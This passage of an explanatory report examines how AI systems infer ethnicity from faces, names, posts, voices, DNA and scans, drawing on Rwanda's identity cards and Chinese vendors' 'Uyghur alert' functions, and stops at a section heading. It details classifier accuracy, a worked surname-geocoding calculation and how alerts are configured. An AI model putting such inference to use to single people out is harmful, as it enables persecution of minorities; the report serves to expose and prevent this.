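# Preventing AI systems from being configured to select people by ethnic traits

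## What it means for an AI system to select people by ethnicity

Ethnic selection means singling people out for different treatment because of their actual or perceived ethnicity. Police officers, border guards and clerks have long done this by sight and from paper files. United Nations guidance calls it racial profiling when police rely to any degree on race, colour, descent or origin in deciding whom to investigate. Artificial intelligence mainly changes the scale. Software can estimate ethnicity from a face, a voice, a name or an official record, and it can do so for everyone who walks past a camera, without anyone watching until an alert appears.

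Researchers use the term demographic inference for estimating a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity from other data about a person. The usual tool is an attribute classifier, a model that puts each face, voice or record into one of a fixed set of categories. Most of the equipment used with it, such as cameras, databases and search software, also has ordinary uses, so preventing ethnic selection takes more than banning one type of product.

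### Three steps at a checkpoint

Ethnic selection has three steps. First, software infers a person's ethnic trait, or an official reads it from a record. Next, a rule links the trait to an action. Finally, that action is carried out on the person.

In an invented country with a northern minority, police run a checkpoint on a bridge. A camera photographs each driver, and a classifier labels the driver "northerner" or "other". The regional commander has set a rule that a red light comes on in the booth whenever the label is "northerner". When it does, the officer on duty waves the car aside, searches it and holds the driver for two hours.

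The officer may see only the light, never the label. The company that trained the classifier may be in another country and may have sold it to count customers in shops. The commander never meets a driver. Each can describe their own part in fairly innocent terms, but the driver still loses two hours for being a northerner.

A system can select people by ethnicity without a camera. If the national register has a field for ethnicity, a card reader can supply the same label, and the rest of the chain stays the same. The system can also work without an ethnic label. If most northerners live in two districts, a rule that stops cars registered there will stop mostly northerners, even though the word "northerner" appears nowhere in the system. The district is then a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for ethnicity because the two are correlated.

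A safeguard can break the chain at any step, but it works better at some steps than at others. Removing the rule but keeping the labels leaves a database that the next commander can use. Requiring officers to have another ground for a search helps only if the requirement is enforced, and officers who see a red light will be tempted to find one.

### What "configured" means

Configuring a system means setting what it should detect, and what should happen when it does, after its makers have finished building it. The setting may be a box in a menu that lists "ethnicity" beside "hat" and "glasses", an alert rule like the commander's, or a search term that an operator types into a video archive. With a general-purpose AI model, it may be just a written instruction in everyday language.

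Suppose the transport ministry of the same country suspects its officers of stopping northerners too often. It installs the same camera and classifier on the same bridge, discards names and number plates, and compares northerners' share of the drivers whom officers stop with their share of all traffic. The software is identical to the commander's, but the ministry has configured it to produce a monthly table, which might lead to an end to the searches.

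The person who configures an AI system matters as much as the person who builds it. The builder still has influence, because a product with no ethnicity option is harder to misuse than one where a single click turns that option on. But an inspector who examines the software on delivery may find nothing wrong, because nobody has misused it yet. Two years later, a commander can add a rule that selects people by ethnicity and delete it before the next inspection.

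### Biased error and deliberate selection

Public argument about AI and ethnicity has mostly concerned biased error, where a system makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Suppose the checkpoint camera instead matched drivers against photographs of wanted criminals, and produced false matches for northerners far more often than for anyone else. Innocent northerners would then spend hours proving who they are. Biased error can happen without anyone intending it, and better accuracy reduces it. With fewer false matches, the police detain fewer innocent people.

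Deliberate selection is different because its purpose is to find northerners, so a more accurate classifier can lead the police to search more people for being northerners. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross the bridge in a day and 100 of them are northerners. A poor classifier correctly labels 60 of the northerners and mislabels 90 other drivers as northerners. An improved version correctly labels 95 northerners and mislabels only 9 other drivers. By ordinary engineering standards it is much better, because it cuts mistaken searches from 90 to 9 a day and total searches from 150 to 104. It also raises the number of people searched for being northerners from 60 to 95.

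The usual remedies for biased error therefore do nothing against deliberate selection, and some make it worse. A supplier might add more photographs of northerners to the training data, test the classifier on every group and publish excellent results for all of them. Those results would be a good reason to trust a system for matching wanted criminals. For a system whose job is to find northerners, they are a measure of how few will get past it. (The two harms can also occur together, as when a system for finding one minority keeps mislabelling members of another.)

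Data gathered to detect discrimination can also teach software to sort people by race. Researchers who want to measure bias need faces with ethnic or racial labels, and they have published large collections of them. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a race classifier on each of four such collections, all from work on fairness in computer vision, to criticise the labels.

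### Poor categories can still do harm

Khan and Fu's main finding was that the four collections grouped people differently, even though all used nominally the same categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. The classifiers often gave the same face different labels, and each was less accurate, on average, on the other three collections than on its own.

The researchers tested whether gaps in the types of face each collection contained could explain the disagreement. They cut each collection into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. For three of the four collections, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole collections did, although each third had far fewer pictures. This suggests that the people who labelled the photographs followed different rules about race in different collections.

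Khan and Fu also gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups and measured how far the four classifiers agreed about each, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but only 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Balochi, from the western edge of South Asia. Gambians scored 0.89 and Ethiopians 0.58, though a category defined by African origin would include both. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but it is plausible, as Khan and Fu suggest, that the labels rest partly on stereotypes and that groups that do not fit them do not belong clearly to any one category.

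Ethnic categories are social and vary from country to country. The four-part scheme draws partly on the United States census. It has no category for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and no obvious one for people from the Middle East or North Africa. Khan and Fu point out that it should count the people of north-east India as South Asian, although many have features that a lay observer would call East Asian. It would also put nearly everyone in Rwanda into a single category, missing the distinction between Hutu and Tutsi on which the 1994 genocide was based.

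A system that selects people by ethnicity can harm them even if its labels are wrong or its categories have no genetic basis. A driver whom the classifier wrongly labels a northerner goes through the same search as one it labels correctly, and "correctly" only means that the label matches the judgment of whoever labelled the training pictures. An authority that wants to persecute a group already has its own idea of who belongs to it, and needs software that reproduces that idea consistently enough to act on.

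### The ethnicity entry on Rwandan identity cards

Rwanda's population has a Hutu majority, a Tutsi minority and a very small group called the Twa. A 1956 census put them at about 83, 17 and 1 per cent, but the categories were less precise than these figures. *Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda* (Vervust, 2012) explains that the same person could be both Hutu and Tutsi depending on the context, and that a man from a Hutu family might pass as Tutsi if he grew rich. Belgian colonial administrators tended to see this as dishonesty. Local elites also influenced how people were classified. In 1936 an administrator in Nyanza reported that the nobles had pushed several Tutsi families "of dubious origins" into the Hutu category.

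The Belgians introduced identity booklets in Rwanda that recorded the holder's ethnic group. Historians give different starting dates, from 1926 to 1935. Kwibuka's *1 january 1932*, a page on Rwanda's genocide remembrance site, describes the booklets as a means of controlling the population. Vervust agrees that they hardened the categories, because each person now had to belong to only one, but she does not think recording ethnicity was their main purpose. The booklet also held tax receipts, a residence permit, a medical passport and a firearms licence. The census cards that supplied its information listed "race" as one item among many, with three printed options.

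After independence, a government that claimed to speak for the Hutu majority kept the ethnic entry on identity cards. According to Piton (2019), in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?*, a history of the cards, the state used the entry to control the place of Tutsi in society and to hold them to quotas. Many people tried to get round it, and officials worried constantly about forgery. One survivor, Jovithe Ryaka, told a Paris court in 2018 that a clerk, a friend from his football team, had written "Hutu" on his new card, saying it would be useful one day. The mayor noticed, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued another card marked "Tutsi".

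In November 1990, President Juvénal Habyarimana announced that Rwanda's new identity cards would leave out ethnicity. War had recently begun with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel movement that the government identified with the Tutsi. The extremist newspaper *Kangura* campaigned against the change, calling it a Tutsi trick. The government had still not distributed the new cards when the genocide began in April 1994.

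Within a hundred days, the killers murdered more than half a million people, three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999). Piton puts the dead at between 800,000 and a million. Soldiers, militiamen and civilians demanded papers at roadblocks, often only a few hundred metres apart. The prefect of Kigali, the capital, read out on national radio which documents travellers had to show. A United Nations officer later testified that at a church in the Gikondo district, gendarmes took the adults' cards and compared them with a list of names before militiamen came in with machetes and clubs. As at the invented checkpoint, a recorded trait and a rule about whom to stop led to a consequence, in this case death.

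Errors in a system built to find people let some of them escape. Some people lived because their card was wrong. Piton tells of a Tutsi woman who had obtained a Hutu card in 1979. Killers led her to the edge of a pit four times and let her go each time after she showed it. A hotel worker in the town of Butare survived with a card he had altered himself, but he thought it worked only because nobody there knew him.

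A false card did not always protect its holder. A young woman named Claudette, whose story Piton takes from the political scientist Timothy Longman, had a Hutu card and had met little discrimination before 1994. When rumours spread about her family, a delegation travelled to her father's home region and learned that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. The killers then came for the family. Elsewhere, killers judged people by height and features or asked their neighbours. The cards were therefore not the cause of the genocide, and the killers did not depend on them. Ramapo College, in a teaching page on the cards, argues that ethnic entries do not automatically lead to genocide but can make it easier. The hotel worker's case suggests that the cards helped the killers most among strangers, where there were no neighbours to ask. Software that guesses ethnicity from a face would be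 most useful to a persecutor in the same places, and it would not require the victim to carry a card.

Eulade Rwigema, whose wife and two daughters died in the massacre at Kabarondo church, brought his old identity card to the same Paris trial. The mayor on trial had signed it in April 1993. Rwigema told the court, "It is because of this document that I was persecuted."

Rwanda removed ethnicity from its identity cards in 1996, and its constitution now rejects ethnic classification. Minority Rights Group reports that experts are concerned that this policy overlooks the needs of particular groups and denies people the right to identify with one. Elsewhere, researchers use ethnic data to test whether software fails some groups more often than others, and doctors use it to study illnesses that are more common in some populations. Census offices collect it to show governments which groups have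 worse housing, schooling or work.

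## How software infers ethnicity and how often it is right

Rwanda's identity cards listed the holder's ethnic group. When no document records ethnicity, software has to estimate it from other data, and researchers have studied faces the most. Reported accuracy ranges from zero to over 95 per cent. Much of this variation comes from which groups a test includes, how the researchers chose the pictures, and who decided which answers were correct.

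### From a photograph to a label

A face attribute classifier works in three steps. First, a detector finds and crops each face in the picture. Next, a neural network, which is a calculation with millions of adjustable values, turns the cropped image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar faces produce similar embeddings. Finally, the classifier uses the embedding to score every category and labels the face with the highest-scoring one.

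Developers train the network on thousands of faces that people have labelled, adjusting its values little by little until its scores mostly agree with the labels. The finished classifier can return only the categories on its list, so it assigns one of them even to a person from another group.

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) presented a collection of labelled faces, still used by researchers, that was meant to correct earlier collections in which most faces were white. It holds 108,501 pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three online workers judged each face, without asking the person pictured. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label, and if all three differed, the picture went to three more. Kärkkäinen and Joo found very few Pacific Islanders or Native Americans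 and dropped both categories, so a classifier trained on FairFace has to assign a Samoan to one of the seven remaining groups.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can also infer ethnicity without being trained to do so. Its developers have trained it on a vast number of captioned pictures, so that a picture and a sentence that fits it produce similar lists of numbers. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in such models, explains that each category is written as a short sentence, and the model assigns a picture to the category whose sentence has numbers closest to the picture's. More recent models answer typed questions about a picture.

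Kärkkäinen and Joo reported in 2019 that most commercial providers had stopped offering a race classifier, after incidents such as Google's photo service labelling African Americans as gorillas. General-purpose vision-language models brought the ability back as a by-product, and they make it much easier to choose the categories. The commander at the hypothetical checkpoint no longer needs a supplier that offers "northerner" as a category. Typing the word may be enough, if the training pictures included enough northerners and the model does not refuse.

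### Accuracy by group

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests, none of them used in training. On average, its output matched the human label for 81.5 per cent of the faces. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave nine small vision-language models a multiple-choice question with the same seven categories. They used 1,988 FairFace pictures, with equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. When the pictures included some background around the face, the best model, InternVL2.5, scored 69 per cent and the worst scored 24 per cent.

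The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that received the expected label.

| Group | Classifier of Kärkkäinen and Joo | InternVL2.5, tight crop | InternVL2.5, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93 | 82 | 80 |
| Black | 82 | 93 | 90 |
| East Asian | 76 | 91 | 92 |
| Middle Eastern | 74 | 45 | 58 |
| Indian | 61 | 52 | 70 |
| Southeast Asian | 38 | 19 | 42 |
| Latino | 25 | 50 | 54 |

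The two systems were tested on different pictures, so the table does not measure progress since 2019. Both did well on White, Black and East Asian faces and badly on Southeast Asian and Latino ones. Results for a single group depend heavily on the source of the pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier gave the expected label to 51 per cent of Southeast Asian faces in the protest pictures but only 15 per cent in the news photographs.

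The mistakes follow patterns that differ between models. LaViDa-Dream, one of the nine models, labelled 84 per cent of Southeast Asian faces and 63 per cent of Latino faces as East Asian. A related model, LaViDa-LLaDA, mostly labelled the same Latino faces Indian or White. Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that the two share a training procedure and the component that processes images, but use different language models. Ambiguous faces alone cannot explain why their mistakes differ. Whether a Latino driver gets into trouble at a checkpoint might therefore depend on which language model the supplier chose, for unrelated reasons.

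The area around the face also affects accuracy. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas left more of it in the picture, InternVL2.5's accuracy on Indian faces rose from 52 to 70 per cent, probably because hair, clothing and surroundings helped. For an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the wider crop improved the overall score but cut accuracy on White faces from 80 to 62 per cent. A system that responds partly to clothes or a street scene may behave quite differently on a camera in another town.

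*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into a category called "Others" because the FairFace classifier often confused them. The classifier labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and labelled Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often.

Higher scores usually come from easier tests. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports 95.84 per cent accuracy, but it used only four ethnic categories and a small classifier trained on a vision-language model's face embeddings. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) assembled pictures for a race classifier by keeping only those where three models agreed with one another and with a word in the caption. A test on such pictures leaves out most people whose appearance is ambiguous,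 though a street camera would still film them.

Some of these studies use skin tone as a substitute for race, but it is a poor one. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour in their pictures and found that it could not separate East Asian from White faces. Models also differ greatly in how accurately they classify skin tone. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), three open-weight models, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, identified darker skin types correctly between 0 and 5 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini scored between 78 and 97 per cent on every type. The results for the small models in Atabuzzaman and Thomas's test are therefore weak evidence of what the largest commercial models can do.

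Every figure for race in FairFace pictures measures agreement with the impressions of online workers, who may be wrong about how the person identifies.

### Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

Broad categories such as "East Asian" are of little use to an authority that wants to find one minority among its own citizens. In 2018, four academics in China and one in Australia published a study of that narrower task, "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", in a Wiley journal. They recruited 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, 100 each of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean ethnicity, and took more than 7,000 photographs, according to the news site Coda Story.

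The best result was 78 per cent accuracy, from a region covering the eyes, nose and mouth, according to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an investigation by IPVM, a research group that covers the surveillance industry. Guessing among three equal groups would give 33 per cent. The students were between 18 and 22 and posed for frontal pictures in ideal light, conditions far from those at a railway station. The study also had no category for the Han, who make up the great majority of China's population, so its result does not show how often the method would mistake a Han passer-by for a Uyghur. Chinese companies have nonetheless sold police cameras that try to make that distinction.

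The paper attracted little attention until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter. Critics objected to its purpose and its treatment of the students. The researchers had suggested that the work might help anthropologists study how facial features evolve. But Needham reported for Reuters that the Chinese government had funded the work and that the researchers saw "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security" for face recognition.

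Wiley at first defended the paper, replying in November 2019 that it was about a technology and not any application of it, and that face recognition research "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". The critics had complained about deliberate selection, whereas this reply would be a good answer to a complaint about biased error. IPVM objected that the paper was about recognising ethnicity, and that the paper's own researchers had found the facial regions unsuitable for general face recognition.

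The dispute over consent had clearer results. Curtin University in Australia, where the co-author Wanquan Liu worked, found in 2021 that Liu had obtained neither the students' informed consent nor the required ethical approval. IPVM obtained the consent form, which did not mention that the study would identify ethnicities. An approval letter from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the researchers submitted the paper. Liu left Curtin for a post at Sun Yat-sen University in China, and Curtin asked Wiley to retract the article. In January 2022 Wiley instead published a note under the article's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). Wiley accepted that the Dalian university had given ethics and consent approval, recorded that Curtin had not, and removed Curtin's name.

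Wiley also issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about an article but leaves it in place. *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (March 2024) concerns the dates of the pictures. The researchers said they had collected them in 2014, but pictures from the same set had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper. The engineering society IEEE retracted a separate study that used the same faces, because the database no longer existed and the researchers had not said whether they had consent.

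Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, had pressed Wiley since 2019 to retract the article. He mainly questioned whether anyone needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Uyghurs and Tibetans. Neither the IEEE, in its stated reasons, nor Wiley, in its notices, answered that question. A similar study with complete consent forms and correct dates could have met all the publishers' objections and been just as useful to the police.

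### Precision when the group is small

A classifier with good test scores can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the group's share of the population, the base rate, is low. Suppose cameras capture 1,000,000 faces and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, belong to the group. A classifier with a detection rate of 90 per cent correctly flags 9,000 members. If its false positive rate is 5 per cent, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 other people. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent.

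Reducing the false positive rate has a large effect because the rate applies to so many people. At 0.5 per cent, the wrong flags fall to 4,950 and precision rises to about 65 per cent. An operator can often reduce false positives by requiring a higher score for a flag, but the software will then miss more members of the group. Cutting false positives tenfold while still detecting 90 per cent of the group requires a better classifier.

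Atabuzzaman and Thomas's results show how misleading a test with equal groups can be when the group being sought is a small share of the population. LLaVA-1.5 gave the expected label to 99 per cent of East Asian faces in tight crops, but it also labelled 13 per cent of White faces East Asian. In a town with 1,000 East Asian and 99,000 White residents, those rates would produce about 990 correct flags and 12,900 wrong ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 7 per cent.

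A person whom the software wrongly flags may lose hours to a stop or search, or have to prove that they do not belong to a group, which is difficult if no document records ethnicity. The people most often misidentified will probably be those who resemble the group, including members of other minorities. Someone the software mislabels once will probably be mislabelled again at the next check, since neither their face nor the software will have changed.

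A correct flag can harm the person more than a wrong one, because the authority may hold a record that ties them to the group. They cannot clear themselves by showing the software made a mistake. In the example, the 1,000 members the software missed avoid this check, though they may be flagged at another camera.

Low precision therefore gives little protection against deliberate selection. In the first calculation, group members make up 1 per cent of passers-by but 15 per cent of the people flagged and stopped. Officers who can then ask for papers or listen to an accent will find group members about fifteen times as often per stop as they would with random stops. The 49,500 people stopped who are not in the group lose time, but an authority intent on finding the group may not care.

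### Surnames and addresses

Software can also infer ethnicity from names. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new information arrives, to combine census figures on the ethnicity of people with each surname and of people living in each area (Dasanaike, 2026, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*).

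Suppose that 30 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 70 per cent to group B. A person with this surname lives in a district that is home to 0.4 per cent of the country's A population and 0.1 per cent of its B population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 for A and 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for B. The probability that the person belongs to A is then

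0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.0007) ≈ 0.63.

Adding the address changes the person's probable group from B to A. If the software must assign one label, it will assign A and be wrong for 37 per cent of such people.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its version in 2014 for fair-lending checks. Many lenders do not record borrowers' race, so an examiner checking whether Black borrowers pay more for car loans has to estimate it. The examiner can count the person in the example as 63 per cent of a member of A and 37 per cent of a member of B, and add up thousands of these fractions without labelling any individual. A police force that used the same figure to choose whom to visit would have to label each person as a member of one group or the other.

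The calculation assumes that within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live, which is often untrue. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that BISG mislabelled Black and Hispanic voters as White more often in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods. Such errors can distort a fairness check, because counting some better-off Black people as White changes both groups' averages. In the study, BISG made several racial gaps look smaller than they were.

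Language models can now infer ethnicity from a name alone more accurately than BISG. Dasanaike tested them on equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from the Florida and North Carolina voter files, in which voters state their own race. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8 per cent of voters when given their full name and location, compared with 78.0 per cent for a version of BISG that also used first and middle names. The largest gains were for groups that BISG identifies poorly. Gemini correctly identified 82 per cent of Black voters, compared with 67 per cent for BISG, and 73 per cent of Asian voters, compared with 60 per cent. Without any location, Gemini's overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

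Memorisation of the voter files, which Dasanaike considered, is an unlikely explanation for the models' advantage. The advantage also appeared in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are not posted publicly, and accuracy held up for invented names and for people who registered after the models' training ended.

In a wider comparison of 35 models, 30 beat basic BISG in all four states. Eleven of those 30 were open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines. Newer and more elaborate models were not always better. When GPT-5.4 mini was set to reason at length before answering, it labelled 91 per cent of a balanced sample White and was right for only a third of the voters. With that setting off, it was right for 73 per cent.

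BISG works only where a census has published tables of surnames by group, and only for the groups in those tables. Language models can classify people without such tables. In Lebanon, where the voter register records religious sect, Gemini classified 66.5 per cent of voters correctly among the seven largest sects. It was right for 97 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but for only 34 per cent of Greek Catholics, who share many names with other sects. Among Indian members of parliament from two historically disadvantaged categories, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, it identified the correct category 99 per cent of the time. When it had to sort people into four caste categories, its accuracy was 75 per cent on land records from Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, and 58 per cent among village heads in Rajasthan, where they often do not.

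Dasanaike also compared the models' totals with national censuses. Gemini estimated that Yezidis made up 1.0 per cent of Armenia's population, close to the official 1.2 per cent. Totals can match even when a model misidentifies individuals, because a wrongly included person and a missed one cancel out. The models did poorly with Indigenous people in Costa Rica who have Spanish names.

For prevention, the most worrying use is in countries that have chosen not to record ethnicity. The earlier version of the study presents language models as a way for researchers to work in places such as France, which prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data. Anyone with a list of names can use the same method. If a government removes ethnicity from its files, as Rwanda did, others may still be able to infer it, at least where groups use different names.

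### Posts and voices

Software can infer race more accurately when it also has a person's writing. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 progressively more information from 263 American accounts on X. From the username and display name, it chose the expected race from five categories for 69 per cent of the users. The short profile text raised this to 72 per cent, one post to 77 and three posts to 80. Adding the profile picture brought accuracy to 85 per cent, though the researchers had to switch to another model, GPT-4o, for that stage.

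These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Yang and colleagues lacked self-reported race for most users, so trained annotators judged it, mainly from selfies. They excluded anyone whose race seemed unclear. In the last stage, the model received some of the same pictures the annotators had used. The gains from text are still informative, because people can give clues to their ethnicity without meaning to, such as by mentioning a festival or mixing Spanish with English in a post.

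Speech carries similar clues, and immigration authorities already use them. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), a guide based on a survey of immigration lawyers and campaigners, lists language recognition software among the technologies states use on migrants. Germany's asylum office introduced dialect software in 2017 for applicants without identity papers. The applicant speaks into a telephone, and the software estimates the probability that the recording is in each of several languages or dialects. An official can compare the result with the country the applicant claims to come from.

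Dialect recognition software infers where a speaker comes from, which is only loosely connected with ethnicity or nationality. Dialects cross borders, and people who have fled a war may have grown up in a neighbouring country. The share of applicants who are honest also matters. Suppose that 95 of 100 asylum applicants name their true country and that the software correctly identifies 85 per cent of speakers. It would contradict about 14 honest applicants and at most 5 dishonest ones. An official who treated a mismatch as evidence of lying would usually be wrong, and the applicant could lose protection as a result.

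### DNA and medical images

Police can also estimate origin from DNA left at a crime scene. The Intercept (2021) describes a German database of 300,000 Y-chromosome profiles, stored without names. Police often use them to find a suspect's likely region of origin and then make assumptions about ethnicity. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, so it reflects only one of a man's sixteen great-great-grandparents. A man can carry a Y chromosome that is common in one group but have grown up in another and identify with it.

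A reference database needs samples from the groups it is meant to distinguish, and collecting these samples in China has drawn the same objections as the Dalian photographs. Moreau reviewed 529 Chinese papers on forensic genetics from 2011 to 2018. Of those with police or justice-system involvement, 17 per cent included genetic data on Tibetans and 22 per cent on Uyghurs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. Each group makes up less than 1 per cent of China's population.

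In 2021, two Springer Nature journals retracted papers based on Uyghur DNA. Li Caixia, a senior police official and the chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, co-wrote both. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* criticizes the publisher for acting only after outside researchers had raised the alarm. Another journal later retracted 18 genetics papers on Chinese minorities, according to California Insider's *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies*. One of them used DNA from 120 Tibetans, and four of its eight authors worked for public security departments. Retractions may discourage researchers who need publications for their careers, but they don't make the police give up the DNA samples.

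In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Given a random member of a racial group and a random non-member, the X-ray models scored the member higher 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Radiologists cannot normally see a patient's race in an X-ray. Body size and differences in disease did not explain the result, and the models still worked on degraded images. A hospital that removes names and ethnicity from its scans before sharing them may therefore still reveal patients' race. Removing that signal would be difficult, because Gichoya and colleagues could not establish which image features the models used.

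## Ethnicity alerts in camera networks in China and Russia

Camera software sold to police often labels each face it detects with an approximate age, a sex, and details such as glasses or a beard. In China and Russia, some suppliers added ethnicity to these labels. An operator can then set an alert for one ethnic group as easily as for a stolen car.

### From a field to an alarm

When a camera detects a face, it sends the picture to software that fills in a record with a fixed set of fields. The supplier's guide for programmers lists these fields and their possible values. A guide from Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, had an ethnicity field with two values, "Uyghur" and "Non-Uyghur". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-west China. Tiandy, another Chinese manufacturer, had a race field with the values "yellow", "black", "white" and "the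 Uyghurs".

Both examples come from *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021). Healy works for IPVM, the research group that investigated the Dalian face study, and wrote the document as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London that examined China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

Once police set a rule for the value "Uyghur" in the ethnicity field, the software can alert the control room with the picture and location of anyone it labels that way. Dahua's police software, Heart of City, offered this function as "real-time Uyghur warnings", according to a company document from December 2019. A second document, from March 2020, listed types of people whom police could track, including "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Healy could not find out how the software or the police decided who belonged in that group.

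Some products also return a confidence score. A guide from the cloud company Kingsoft showed a sample face that the software rated as Uyghur with 48.7 per cent confidence. The minimum score that the operator chooses determines whether such a face sets off an alarm.

Healy stresses that a face recognition system does not learn to detect ethnicity by itself. It compares two pictures to judge whether they show the same person, which requires no ethnic label. To build a Uyghur detector, a company had to gather thousands of Uyghur faces and have people label them, probably over thousands of hours. Hikvision, the world's largest surveillance manufacturer, advertised jobs labelling images and video at a paramilitary police camp in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and accepted only Han applicants. It deleted the advertisements when IPVM asked about them and denied that the institute named in them existed.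 Healy could not establish what the labels were for. The companies in Healy's evidence had to decide to build their ethnic classifiers, though general-purpose vision-language models have since made such classifiers easier to obtain.

### The Huawei and Megvii test

The best-documented case is a test by Huawei, China's largest technology company, and Megvii, one of the country's largest face recognition firms. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes the test report, dated 8 January 2018. Huawei had marked the report confidential and prohibited sharing it without permission, but IPVM found it on Huawei's European website through a Google search.

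Huawei and Megvii were checking whether their products worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the face recognition software. The processors were Tesla P4 chips from the American company NVIDIA, and the report praised their performance. IPVM could not tell whether NVIDIA knew its chips, which anyone could buy, were being used this way.

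Huawei listed dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's software that it had verified, including "Uyghur alert", which was marked "passed". Elsewhere in the report, the software also passed for identifying ethnicity as part of its "face attribute analysis". The report therefore covered both parts of the mechanism, the ethnicity field and the alert. A pass in a compatibility test means that a function ran on the other company's equipment. It does not measure how often the software labelled people correctly, and the report did not mention any place where police had installed the system.

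Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" and had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how the company could be certain, and Huawei deleted the document. A week after IPVM's article, Huawei added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Its French branch said that Huawei was not involved in the application layers that determine how customers use its technology. That is hard to reconcile with the report, in which Huawei itself verified an application called "Uyghur alert".

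Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's article "purely slander" in a fax to the broadcaster CNBC and said that face recognition in China did not target any ethnic group.

The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the findings. The head of communications at Huawei Denmark also resigned over them, telling a journalist that he could not explain the alarm. Megvii's ethics arrangements look weak in retrospect. When it tried to list its shares in 2019, it named an executive of the French company Schneider Electric as a member of its AI ethics committee, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

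### Patents

After the test report came to light, IPVM searched Chinese patent filings and found similar functions at several companies. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, applied in July 2018 to patent a system that could label passers-by as Han or Uyghur. In its June 2019 application, Megvii listed more categories, including "non-Han", "non-Uyghur" and "unknown", and said the system could connect directly to face recognition that the police had already built. SenseTime, another large face recognition company, gave the example of a user searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard.

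Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports how the companies responded. Huawei said that the research project was about recognising people in different postures and had never included identifying race. It asked the patent office for permission to delete the passage. Megvii said that readers could misunderstand the wording of one application and that it would withdraw the application. It said that another predated the ethics code it adopted in mid-2019. SenseTime and four other firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, said that the references to ethnicity did not reflect the purpose of their systems.

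Some of these answers may be true. Patent applicants often describe more uses than they intend to develop, to make the patent as broad as possible, and a patent does not prove that a product exists. Baidu's application mentioned ethnicity without naming any group. The filings are better evidence of what engineers and patent lawyers considered a normal example than of what the companies built. Several companies independently chose the distinction between Han and Uyghur, which matters to very few customers apart from the Chinese state.

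### What Chinese police ordered

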